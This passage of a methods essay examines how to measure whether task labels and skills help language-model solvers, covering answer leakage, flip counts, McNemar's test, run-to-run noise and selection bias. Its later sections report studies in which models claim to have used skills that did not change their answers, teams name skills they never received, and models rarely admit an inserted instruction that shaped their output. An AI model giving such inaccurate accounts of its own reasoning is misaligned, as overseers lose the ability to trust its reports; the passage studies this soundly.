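|---|---|
| Derivation wording | A phrase such as "simplifies to" or "yields" |
| Equations | At least three equals or congruence signs |
| Long formulas | At least two formulas of 30 characters or more |
| Large numbers | A whole number with three or more digits |
| Result wording | A phrase such as "the answer" or "we get" |
| Many formulas | At least four formulas |

They used the score to filter the training data, removing every example whose preplan scored above 2, even if the final answer was right. They also used it as a penalty during reinforcement learning, subtracting a tenth of the reward for a correct answer for each point above 2.

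The filter removed a preplan for an integral around a circle, which had a score of 4. This preplan stated that both problematic points lay inside the circle and outlined how to multiply two series and extract the coefficient that gives the answer. The preplan that named the Chinese remainder theorem and factored 1001 scored 2, so the filter kept it.

The score is better at detecting text that looks like a calculation than at detecting leaked information. Under these rules, an otherwise clean preplan could include "The answer is 991" and still pass, with one point for the wording and one for the three-digit number. "The remainders are 4, 1 and 3" would score zero. The program never compares the preplan with the correct answer, and it can't distinguish between numbers copied from the problem and numbers the model computed.

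Adding the penalty raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.8 to 2.2 points in the four models, so it still seems to have been useful in training. These models wrote their own preplans without seeing the answer, so a calculation in the preplan brought in no outside information. Such a calculation would still confound a label experiment, because replacing the preplan would remove completed work along with the category.

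### Replacing the values

Another check is to remove a label's specific values but keep the rest of its wording. An, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) did this in *STaD* with hints much more explicit than labels. A large model broke each problem into steps, solved them, and rewrote the problem with some of the steps already done. In one problem, a farmer's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. A rewritten version might state that nine eggs remain for sale, so the solver only has to multiply nine by $2.

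For the check, the researchers took questions about dates and times that three small models had failed at first but solved when given enough completed steps. They then replaced the values in those steps with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". With the placeholders, accuracy was 7.6 percent for Qwen2.5 7B, 14.4 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.3 percent for Granite 3.3 8B. The comparison figures are 0 percent without help and 100 percent with the completed steps because the researchers selected the questions on that basis.

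An and colleagues present this as evidence that the effect of their hints is distinct from leakage. But it shows that almost all of the benefit came from the intermediate answers rather than from breaking the problem into steps. They supplied those answers deliberately to find out which steps a model couldn't do, so this isn't a flaw in their study. In a test of task labels, however, the same result would be a clear sign of leakage.

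The check is easy to adapt by replacing the remainders with a placeholder, so `remainders_4_1_3_for_7_11_13` would become `remainders_[VALUE]_for_7_11_13`. The label's benefit came from the values if it disappears after this change, and from the method if it remains, although the label still contains the factors of 1001.

An and colleagues also tested whether the steps were enough without the problem. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the steps and their answers, leaving out the original question and the final answer. It recovered the final answer for 87.5 percent of GSM8K problems and for about 99 percent in each of the other two collections. The researchers wanted high figures, because these show that the steps cover the whole solution. If a task label gave similar figures, the solver would hardly need the problem.

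### Before or after solving

Skills written before anyone solves the problem have performed badly, so writing labels that early to prevent leakage may make them less useful. The version of *SkillsBench* that Huang cites found no average benefit from model-written skills, which the models wrote before attempting the task. In the current version, human-written skills raise the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent across 18 combinations of model and agent software. That gain is probably larger than it would be on ordinary tasks, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference.

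The test of self-written skills has since changed. One session is now told to write the skills without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempts the task with only those skills. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Agent and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
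| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Agents did worse with self-written skills than with none, but the content of the skills may not be the main reason. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never mentioned the skills. With Claude Code, writing the skills sometimes used up effort needed for the task.

The clearest success of a self-written skill was a case of leakage. The task was to repair a web page whose layout shifted, and Claude could inspect the page in the session where it wrote the skill. The skill named the exact faulty components, listed every element that the grading program would check, and gave an order for the repairs. Claude passed with this skill and failed with the human-written one, which contained only general guidance. Writing the label first therefore does not prevent leakage if the labeller can examine the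 material the solution comes from.

Goedecke, in *LLM-generated skills work, if you generate them afterwards*, objects to having a model write a skill before it starts a task, because the model can only put its existing knowledge into the skill, and reasoning models already think about a task before they begin. Goedecke had OpenAI's Codex work out how to make a small model constantly bring up a subject by altering its internal activity. Codex first altered the activity too late in the network and used far too little data. After it succeeded, it wrote a skill that a fresh Codex session used to get the technique working on another model straight away. A skill written at the start would have included the early mistakes.

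This is one anecdote, and the second task was almost the same as the first. But it doesn't conflict with the leakage rule, which only requires that the experience come from problems other than the test problem.

*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such experience carries over. It has 30 families of six related tasks. An agent attempts the first three tasks in a family, and a model turns the record of those attempts and the grader's feedback into a skill. The researchers then freeze the skills and test the agent on the other three tasks, which place the same procedure in a new context, offer a tempting shortcut, or require several skills together.

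When the agents repeated the original tasks with skills from that experience, seven of the ten models did better than they had with no skills, and the average gain across all ten was 4.0 points. On the new tasks, eight did worse, and the average loss was 2.6 points. Skills written before any attempt lowered the new-task average by the same amount, so experience brought no advantage there. Updating the skills after every learning task, not only after failures, brought the average to 0.4 points above the average with no skills.

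The results behind these averages vary a lot, and each model attempted only 90 new tasks per condition, so a difference of two or three points amounts to two or three tasks. Still, the skills helped on the problems they came from but not on new ones, as with the ICML cards.

Experience did help agents that received condensed records of the earlier attempts instead of a skill. They passed 37.6 percent of the new tasks on average, compared with 34.7 percent for agents given nothing and 32.1 percent for agents given the skills from experience. Lei and colleagues suggest that turning the records into skills discards details the agents could have used. Their results support Goedecke's view that experience contains useful knowledge, but not the view that a model can reliably turn it into a good skill.

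### A procedure for keeping answers out of labels

1. **Write the labels before solving.** Save every label before the solver starts, and don't revise any of them after seeing its answers. If the solver writes its own label, it should do so before any calculation.

2. **Hide the answer from the labeller.** The labeller should get the text of the problem and, if possible, a fixed list of labels. It should not get the reference answer, a worked solution, the grading program or feedback from earlier attempts. Using the solver's own model as the labeller prevents a stronger model from passing on its solution.

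3. **Exclude source problems.** If the system retrieves cards or examples, remove everything made from the test problems, including reworded copies and copies with different numbers. A run with these items left in shows how much they were contributing.

4. **Try to predict the answer from the label alone.** Give a strong model the label and the form of the answer, such as "a whole number from 0 to 1000", but not the problem. Then repeat this with labels shuffled among problems on the same topic. If the model does better with the real labels, they contain information about the answers beyond what the topic provides.

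A label can pass this last test and still contain the key step, as `split_1001_into_7_11_13` does, even though it is not enough to work out the answer, 991. The experimenter can check for this by keeping the label and changing the problem's numbers. If 1001 becomes 1309, which is 7 × 11 × 17, `chinese_remainder_theorem` still fits, but `split_1001_into_7_11_13` does not. A label that helps only with the original numbers probably supplied part of that problem's solution.

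## Measuring the effect: changed answers, noise and selected problems

An experimenter can misjudge the effect of labels by counting the wrong thing, even when the labels contain no part of the answer. The safest starting point is a paired table that records the solver's attempts at each problem, one with the label and one without it.

| | Right with the label | Wrong with the label |
|---|---|---|
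| Right without it | *a* | *c* (harmful flips) |
| Wrong without it | *b* (helpful flips) | *d* |

For *n* problems, two figures follow from the table:

net accuracy change = (b − c) / n

share of problems that flip = (b + c) / n

Most studies publish only the net change in accuracy. Hu and colleagues' measure of reliance is close to the share of answers that flip between right and wrong, but it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. The two measures agree on true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer.

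### Changes that cancel out

When Hu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the wrong procedure under the right name, 42 of its 300 logic answers went from wrong to right and 46 went from right to wrong. The net loss was only four problems, or 1.3 points, although 88 outcomes changed. In the same condition, 54 of GPT-4.1-nano's answers went from wrong to right and 63 went from right to wrong. Someone who saw only the accuracy scores would conclude the skill had done very little.

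On those 88 problems, Qwen's reliance also seems to measure how easily a changed prompt shifted its answers more than whether it used the skill. Its reliance was 29 percent with the correct skill and 44 percent with an irrelevant one. Without any skill it was right 48 percent of the time, about as often as if it had guessed, and a model that uncertain may switch answers whenever the prompt changes. GPT-5.4-mini's reliance was 56 percent with the correct skill and 10 percent with the irrelevant one, which is much better evidence that the skill's content mattered.

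Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found a similar pattern when they replayed conversations in which a user challenges a model's answer. The challenge changed answers several times more often when the model was close to undecided. They also object to reporting a single flip rate, because it counts corrected mistakes and abandoned right answers in the same way. For labels, the simple remedy is to publish *b* and *c* separately.

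### McNemar's test

If a label has no effect on accuracy, a flip is as likely to be helpful as harmful, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how far the flips depart from an even split:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5 percent of the time when there is no effect. With only a few flips, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Problems that come out the same both times do not enter the formula.

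Didolkar and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored 1.44 points higher on GSM8K when they replaced random examples with skill-matched ones. It got 1,244 of the 1,319 test problems right instead of 1,225, a difference of 19. The researchers didn't report how many answers flipped between right and wrong, so the counts in this table are invented.

| Helpful flips | Harmful flips | Difference | z | Probability if there is no effect |
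|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 41 | 19 | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 21 | 19 | 2.4 | 0.015 |

The same 1.44-point gain is significant in the second row but not in the first. The published scores are consistent with an even wider range of flip counts. GPT-4 missed 94 problems with random examples and 75 with matched ones, so there could have been as many as 94 helpful and 75 harmful flips (z = 1.5) or as few as 19 helpful and none harmful (z = 4.4). The gain is significant only if there were 93 or fewer flips in total.

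A rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives a rough estimate of the true number of flips. Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference between them on a problem is usually about p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of them. Applied to GPT-4's two scores, the rule gives between 71 and 87 flips, and z between 2.0 and 2.3. The gain would then be barely significant, but the rule describes pairs of different models, not one model with two sets of examples.

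McNemar's test detects only an imbalance between helpful and harmful flips. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) stored part of a model's working memory at lower numerical precision, which made 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong. The test showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.93), but Rane had first measured the normal rate of flips and could therefore see that the lower precision had roughly doubled it.

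### When identical runs disagree

A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Didolkar and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for the GSM8K comparison, so some answers would probably have changed if they had run the same condition twice.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely next token, reduces this variation but may not remove it. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many requests together, and the order of its additions can depend on which requests share a batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the solution may then change too. In one of Rane's examples, the model answered 13 instead of the correct 26 under a setting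 that should make no difference in exact arithmetic. The first 46 percent of the solution was unchanged, and the first difference was one word added to a sentence.

Rane ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at temperature zero on 3,380 problems from five benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of results that differed between runs with the same settings.

| Difference between the runs | Text | Final answer | Right or wrong |
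|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted the program | 24.56 | 3.01 | 1.38 |
| Sent the requests in another order | 29.00 | 3.57 | 1.72 |

The averages combine benchmarks with very different rates. Reordering the requests, with no change to the prompts, flipped 0.3 to 0.4 percent of outcomes on multiple-choice knowledge questions, 1.3 to 1.6 percent on GSM8K, and about 6 percent on MATH-500, or some 30 of its 500 problems. In a long solution, a switched token has more chances to change the outcome.

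Researchers who use a company's hosted model cannot always control the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models do not support the setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it. The amount of variation between runs also depends on the model and the problems. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), GLM-5 answered 598 multiple-choice questions twice, three months apart, and its two answers were both right or both wrong on 98.5 percent of them. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6-Sol solved 16 in all three runs and another eight in only one or two.

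*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on simple tasks, each in four versions. The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single attempts, but their chance of getting all four versions of a task right four times each averaged only 85.8 percent. These results exaggerate the variation on ordinary problems, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed at least once.

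Noise can also depend on how the experimenter reaches the model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions five times through the companies' programming interfaces and five times through their chat websites. Repeated answers agreed in correctness 2.1 percentage points less often on the websites. Noise measured through one route may therefore be wrong for an experiment that uses the other.

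### What noise does to reliance

Noise flips answers in both directions, so it makes the net accuracy change less certain but does not shift it on average. Reliance counts every change, so noise can only raise it. Even a label that the solver ignores completely will have a reliance above zero if identical runs disagree.

The experimenter therefore needs a baseline from repeated runs of the same condition. Suppose that on one problem the solver is right with probability p when it has the label and q when it does not. The chances that two independent runs disagree on right or wrong are:

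| Runs compared | Chance of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Both with the label | 2p(1 − p) |
| Both without the label | 2q(1 − q) |
| One with and one without | p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) |

Subtracting the average of the first two rows from the third leaves (p − q)². If the label raises the chance of a right answer from 50 to 70 percent, runs with and without it disagree 50 percent of the time, but runs of the same condition disagree 46 percent of the time on average. A single pair of runs per problem would therefore give a reliance of about 50 percent, of which only 4 points come from the label. The excess is also the square of the difference in accuracy, so a 20-point improvement appears as only 4 points. With enough repeats, it is better to estimate p and q for each problem and report their difference.

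One repeat is not enough to set the baseline. Rane restarted the same setup three times, and the number of flipped outcomes ranged from 25 to 62 depending on which two runs were compared. When the baseline came from the two runs that differed least, the third run failed the test for no change, even though its setup was the same. Rane recommends at least three runs.

Hu and colleagues ran each condition once, so their reliance figures include an unknown amount of noise. The noise hardly matters for GPT-5.4-mini's 56 percent on logic problems, but it matters a lot in mathematics. There, reliance on the correct skill ranged from 7 to 20 percent across six models, and reliance on an irrelevant skill ranged from 7 to 19 percent. For Rane's model, about 6 percent of outcomes on the same benchmark flipped with no change to the prompt. The models differ, so the 6 percent is only a rough guide to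 the noise, but the mathematics figures are weak evidence that the correct skill influenced those answers.

### Ways to reduce the noise

The experimenter can reduce noise by running each condition several times and using the share of right answers on each problem. In Wang's example, two models each solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the experimenter compares only their overall scores, the difference must be about 11 points to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

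Majority voting, which takes the most common of several answers, also steadies the result, but it changes what the experiment measures. Voting raised GPT-4's GSM8K score with skill-matched examples from 94.31 to 95.38 percent, nearly as large a gain as matching the examples gave. On MATH, Mixtral scored 2.3 points higher with skill matching than with topic matching when it gave single answers, and 1.7 points higher with a vote of four. The vote may have corrected some mistakes that better examples would have prevented, though the drop from 2.3 to 1.7 points is small enough to be noise. It makes sense for a developer who plans to use voting to test the label with it, but the result won't show how much the label affects a single solution.

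A bootstrap draws a new set of problems from the original set and recalculates the effect. Some problems may appear more than once and others not at all. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results gives a confidence interval. All runs of a problem must stay together in each draw, and so should closely related problems, such as variants of one question. For the net change, an interval from single runs already reflects both run-to-run noise and the choice of problems. For reliance, the bootstrap is misleading because it puts a narrow interval around a figure that noise has raised.

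**Repeatable arithmetic.** Some software can add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. With this option, every repeated run in Rane's experiment produced identical text on all 3,380 problems, and generation was only about 4 percent slower. The option removes the need for a noise baseline, but the experimenter has to run the model on their own server. It also shows only one of the solutions the model might write, so when different answers are almost equally likely, a label's effect may depend on unrelated details of the prompt.

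### When the model chooses the problems

Pairing also protects against the selection bias that arises when a solver decides for itself when to write a label or fetch a skill.

Another case from Cho and Park's skill-search experiment shows this bias in detail. On one sample of 80 programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 6.2 points higher on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the tasks where it did not. But on the 64 tasks where it retrieved one, it scored 15.6 points lower than it had on the same tasks without the search tool. The paired figure comes from 2 helpful and 12 harmful flips:

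(b − c) / n = (2 − 12) / 64 = −15.6 percent

McNemar's exact test gives a probability of 0.013 for a split this uneven. The loss was about as large or larger in two further samples, at 15.9 and 22.2 points. The 6.2-point advantage is much weaker evidence because the comparison group had only 16 tasks, so a single task changes its score by 6.25 points.

The two figures fit together as follows:

apparent advantage = effect on retrieved tasks + difference in difficulty − effect on the other tasks

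The difference in difficulty is the model's accuracy on the tasks where it retrieved a skill minus its accuracy on the others, both measured without the tool. For Gemini, the last two terms must add up to 21.8 points, because 6.2 = −15.6 + 21.8. Either the tasks where it retrieved a skill were easier, or the tool also lowered its accuracy on the tasks where it retrieved nothing, or both.

Across the three samples, the apparent advantage and the paired effect had opposite signs in 14 of 39 cases. Some of these reversals mean little, such as Qwen3-32B's in one sample, where the paired gain of 1.8 points amounts to a single task. Others are too large to dismiss. On MATH-500 problems, Llama 3.3 70B scored 14.2 points higher where it retrieved a skill, but the paired comparison had 3 helpful and 42 harmful flips on 99 attempts, a loss of 39.4 points.

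The paired figure isn't a perfect measure of the skill's effect either. As Cho and Park acknowledge, the run with the tool determines which tasks count. If a model searches only when an attempt is going badly, the counted runs with the tool will include more than their share of unlucky attempts, but the runs without it won't, so the skill will look more harmful than it is. An experimenter could avoid this by letting the model search as usual and deciding at random whether the search returns a skill.

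### Five versions of the search result

Cho and Park partly did this by changing what the search returned for the two models with the most striking reversals. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with having no search tool. Each row pools three runs of 80 tasks.

| Search result | DeepSeek-V3.2, retrieved tasks | DeepSeek-V3.2, all tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, retrieved tasks | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, all tasks |
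|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal skills | −15.9 | −15.8 | −17.9 | −17.9 |
| Empty | undefined | −10.0 | undefined | −15.4 |
| Filler text | −10.2 | −10.8 | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Random, irrelevant skills | −15.1 | −15.4 | −15.4 | −17.9 |
| Corrupted skills | −9.1 | −9.6 | −17.2 | −17.5 |

In the empty condition no task counts as retrieved, so the paired effect on retrieved tasks is undefined and the effect on all tasks is more useful. Across all tasks, DeepSeek lost 10.0 points and Gemini lost 15.4, although neither received any skill text. Much of the harm in the normal condition may therefore come from the presence of the search tool. For example, in about a sixth of DeepSeek's harmful flips, the main failure was in the format of the output, such as traces of the tool left in the final answer.

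The other rows don't support a ranking of the contents. DeepSeek did better with corrupted skills than with normal ones, and Gemini did better with filler than with an empty result. Neither result has an obvious explanation. The normal condition used three different samples of tasks, while the controls used one sample three times. On the tasks common to both conditions, Gemini did worse with normal skills than with filler in all three comparisons, by 3.8 to 14.0 points, but only one difference was significant. DeepSeek did the same or slightly better with normal skills.

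The equivalent of the empty condition for a labelling step keeps the category list and the instructions for choosing a category, but supplies no useful label.

### Selecting problems by their first result

The bias that affected He and colleagues' "easy" and "difficult" problems also arises when experimenters try a label only on problems the solver has failed. Suppose a solver has an 80 percent chance of solving each of 100 problems. It fails about 20 on the first run, and if it tries those again without a label, it will solve about 16. An experimenter who adds a label for the second attempt might credit the label with all 16. No harmful flips can appear, because the experimenter has excluded every problem the solver got right.

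The remedy is to choose the problems with one run and measure the effect with fresh runs, both with and without the label. Kelly and colleagues' benchmark is a reasonable source of problems for such a test if both conditions use fresh runs, even though its failure rates don't represent ordinary tasks.

### Ceiling effects

With random examples, GPT-4 missed only 94 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, so labels could have raised its accuracy by at most 7.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues note that frontier models now often score near the maximum on GSM8K and similar benchmarks. At 99 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a model has only about 13 wrong answers left to correct.

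A ceiling effect also makes labels look harmful. If the solver gets every problem right without a label, any change the label makes to its answers lowers the score. Suppose a label causes errors on 1 percent of problems but corrects the answers to 5 percent of difficult ones. An easy benchmark would show only the errors, because it has no difficult problems for the label to help with.

Counting flipped answers can also show changes that accuracy misses when scores are near the ceiling. On 200 easy logic problems, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that Hu and colleagues tested scored 92 percent without a skill and 93 percent with the correct skill, but 10 percent of its answers changed. The best problems for a label experiment are ones the solver gets right in some runs and wrong in others, because a small influence can change the result. Results on these problems also vary the most between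 runs, so they need the most repeats.

### How many problems a test needs

The number of problems depends on the net change the experimenter hopes to detect, δ, and the share of problems that flip, f. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result in McNemar's test, the approximate number is

n = 7.85 × (f − δ²) / δ²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 corresponds to the 80 percent chance of passing it. A small trial run gives an estimate of f.

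| Net change | 5% of problems flip | 10% flip | 20% flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 15,700 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of problems needed to detect it. For the 1.44-point gain on GSM8K, the formula gives about 1,740 problems with the 61 invented flips and 2,890 with the 101 invented flips. GSM8K has 1,319 problems, so a repeat of the experiment could easily miss the gain even if it is real.

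Repeated runs can make up for a shortage of problems. On MATH-500, Wang found that the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from run-to-run noise, so noise typically accounted for at least four-fifths of the variance. If noise also makes up four-fifths of the variance in a label experiment, averaging four runs per condition reduces the variance to 0.2 + 0.8/4, or 40 percent of its original size. Detecting a 2-point effect with 10 percent flips would then take about 780 problems instead of 1,950. It would also take about 6,200 solutions instead of 3,900, so adding problems requires less computation when more are available.

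## Comparing the model's account of label use with the measured effect

After measuring how many answers a label changes, an experimenter can ask the solver whether it used the label and compare its account with the measured effect. If solvers' accounts were accurate, developers could ask for them instead of running every problem twice. Hu and colleagues made this comparison with twelve models, but they used full written skills, so their results apply to bare labels only by analogy.

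### Asking after the answer

The question about label use has to come after the solver has answered the problem. If the prompt for the ice cream problem ends with "and state whether you used the label", the solver may pay more attention to the label and use it in the solution. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking models to explain their predictions made the predictions less accurate.

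Hu and colleagues therefore recorded each answer first. In a second request, they listed the names of the supplied skills, asked the model to sort them into used and unused, and told it not to solve the problem again. They made the same request after runs without a skill, where the list was empty and any skill the model named was invented.

As a check, they also asked for the answer and the claim together. Claims to have used the correct skill still appeared on 98 to 100 percent of the logic problems. The share of claims that accompanied an unchanged answer typically moved by less than 2 percentage points, and by 10 at most. The timing therefore made little difference here, but asking for the claim afterwards is still safer because the question can't affect the answer.

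### The four cases

Combining the claim with the removal test gives four cases. Hu and colleagues' names for them are in brackets.

| | Model claims use | Model doesn't claim use |
|---|---|---|
| Answer differs without the skill | Used and claimed (faithful explicit use) | Used and not claimed (silent uptake) |
| Answer is the same without the skill | Claimed and not used (performative use) | Neither (correct rejection) |

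"Used" here means only that the answer was different in the run without the skill. Identical runs can also give different answers, so a problem may be in the wrong row of the table.

### What the models claimed

The table shows results for four of the models on the 300 logic problems, in percent.

| Model | Correct skill: answers changed | Correct skill: claimed use | Irrelevant skill: answers changed | Irrelevant skill: claimed use |
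|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 29 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9 | 100 | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1 | 100 | 1 | 0 |

All twelve models claimed to have used the correct skill on at least 97 percent of the problems, while the share of answers that changed ranged from 1 to 56 percent. In mathematics, six models claimed to have used the skill on 87 to 100 percent of problems, and removing it changed 7 to 20 percent of the answers. Because the models claimed use almost every time, their claims can't show which answers depended on the skill.

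Claims about the irrelevant skill varied much more. Qwen2.5 14B never claimed to have used it, although 31 percent of its answers changed. In one of these cases, when judging whether Alex was loud, it answered "False" without a skill and "True", the correct answer, with an irrelevant skill called Problem Formalization, which it then listed as unused. Hu and colleagues count this as silent uptake, but the model's account may be right, since extra text can change an uncertain model's answer even if the model follows none of the advice.

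On the 200 easier logic problems, eight models had perfect scores with or without the skill. They still claimed to have used it, and Hu and colleagues report that 100 percent of these claims were performative. When no answers change, the figure is 100 percent even for a model that claimed use only once, so it doesn't show how often the models claimed use. The results for the irrelevant skill are more informative, because GPT-5.4-mini claimed to have used it on every one of these problems and GPT-5-mini on none.

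The researchers also built teams in which copies of a model took different roles, such as collecting facts, applying rules and checking the result. After runs with no skill, they asked each team which skills it had used and which member had supplied them. Eleven of the twelve teams named a skill or a source on at least 95 percent of the logic problems, and the twelfth did so on 59 percent.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. In a printed example from a run that included a skill, the team listed "logical reasoning" and "derivation" instead of the skill's name. A team without a skill could give the same reply merely to describe its reasoning as logical. That reply would mislead an auditor who wanted to know what the team had received, even though the team had not invented a document.

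### The fidelity score

Hu and colleagues summarise the agreement between claims and changed answers in an attribution fidelity score:

score = 2 × (used and claimed) / [2 × (used and claimed) + (used and not claimed) + (claimed and not used)]

The score runs from 0 to 1 and leaves out the problems where the model neither used nor claimed the skill. The table shows the score for three invented solvers with 100 problems each.

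| Solver | Used and claimed | Used and not claimed | Claimed and not used | Neither | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0.46 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 0.67 |

Solvers A and B both report using the skill on every problem, and B scores higher only because the skill changes more of its answers. Solver C scores lower than B, even though only C's reports help predict whether the skill changed an answer. C reports using the skill on 67 percent of the problems where its answer changed and on 14 percent of the others.

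For a solver that always claims use, the score depends only on its reliance, R, and equals 2R/(1 + R). This explains why GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.72 with the correct skill and GPT-5-mini scored 0.01, although both claimed use on practically every problem. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The score is therefore a poor way to compare how well models can identify what influenced them.

It is more useful to compare how often a model claims use when its answer changed and when it didn't. The published rates allow this comparison for the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which claimed use on only 30 percent of problems when it received the wrong procedure under the right name. It claimed use on about 36 percent of the problems where its answer changed and 27 percent of the others, so its claims gave a little information about whether the answer had changed.

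### Four ways to detect use from a single run

An auditor may have only one run to examine. Hu and colleagues tested four signals that don't require a second run, using 3,600 logic runs with the correct skill. The answer depended on the skill in 34 percent of those runs, so flagging runs at random would be right about 34 percent of the time.

| Signal | Runs flagged (%) | Flagged runs that showed reliance (%) | Reliance cases found (%) |
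|---|---|---|---|
| The model claims it used the skill | 95 | 32 | 90 |
| The reasoning mentions "forward chain" | 7 | 37 | 8 |
| The reasoning resembles the skill's text | 49 | 31 | 45 |
| Another model judges that the skill mattered | 76 | 31 | 69 |

None of the signals did noticeably better than chance. The 37 percent for mentions comes from only about 250 runs, so its 3-point lead could easily be luck. The judge model, which read both the skill and the reasoning, did no better than a simple measure of similarity.

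The test was also hard because some answers probably changed due to noise or the longer prompt, and reading the reasoning could not reliably identify those cases. A fairer test would run each problem several times and check whether the signals predict a change in the chance of a right answer.

### A claim can be true when the answer stays the same

As in the ice cream problem, a solver may be able to get the right category from either the label or the problem itself. If it follows the label and answers 35, it can correctly claim that it used the label. But if it also answers 35 without the label, the removal test counts the label as claimed but not used.

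Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes this redundancy as ubiquitous in neural networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. Two parts of a system, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. When the input is 1, setting A to 0 doesn't change the output, so A seems to have no influence. But when the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output to 1. Swapping a label can likewise reveal an influence that removing it does not.

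*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) raises the same objection to its own test, which removes steps from a chain of thought. Hu and colleagues also accept the objection, because a model may have learned an equivalent procedure in training.

This objection is a good defence of the eight models that solved every easy logic problem, because any correct solution has to follow Forward Chaining's one-way rule, so a model can reasonably claim it used the skill. It is a much weaker defence of GPT-5.4-mini's claims about an irrelevant skill, and it doesn't apply to teams that received no skill.

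An experimenter can look for such hidden use with a problem that has two equally good methods, such as counting the three-scoop selections that include vanilla. The solver can fix one vanilla scoop and choose the other two freely, which gives 15, or subtract the 20 selections without vanilla from the total of 35. If a label recommending subtraction makes the solver subtract more often, the label has affected the solution even though the answer is still 15.

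### Other evidence on self-explanations

Hao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of influence that models don't report. In one query, they asked a model for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century and inserted a sentence into its reasoning telling it to leave out Einstein. The sentence gave either a hostile reason (hatred of humans) or a mild one (pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name). They then asked the model why Einstein was missing. The table shows averages over 50 such queries, in percent. Without an insertion, the expected name appeared in more than 99 percent of lists.

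| Model | Name still listed, hostile reason | Name still listed, mild reason | Admitted the hostile reason | Admitted the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

All three models were much more likely to admit the mild reason than the hostile one, a difference that may partly come from training to avoid offensive statements. The mild reason is a closer comparison for a task label, because a task label is not embarrassing. The measured rates may also be too low, particularly for DeepSeek-R1, because the researchers apparently asked the question after every run, including those in which the name was still on the list.

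An explanation that leaves out an influence may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava argue that models have to compress a lot of computation into a short text. To test this, they sampled many chains of thought for questions where a hint had changed the answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, there was a close to 90 percent chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it. When the hint was given through metadata or black squares, taking more samples barely raised the chance of a mention.

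The 90 percent figure makes mentions of the hint seem more common than they are. If each sample had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 samples would mention it 89 percent of the time. An auditor who read only one explanation would usually see nothing about the professor.

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who found that explanations help observers predict a model's answers to similar questions. To check whether a model explains itself better than another model could, they also replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the percentage of the gap between the observers' unaided accuracy and perfect prediction that each kind of explanation closed.

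| Model family | Its own explanations | Another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 |

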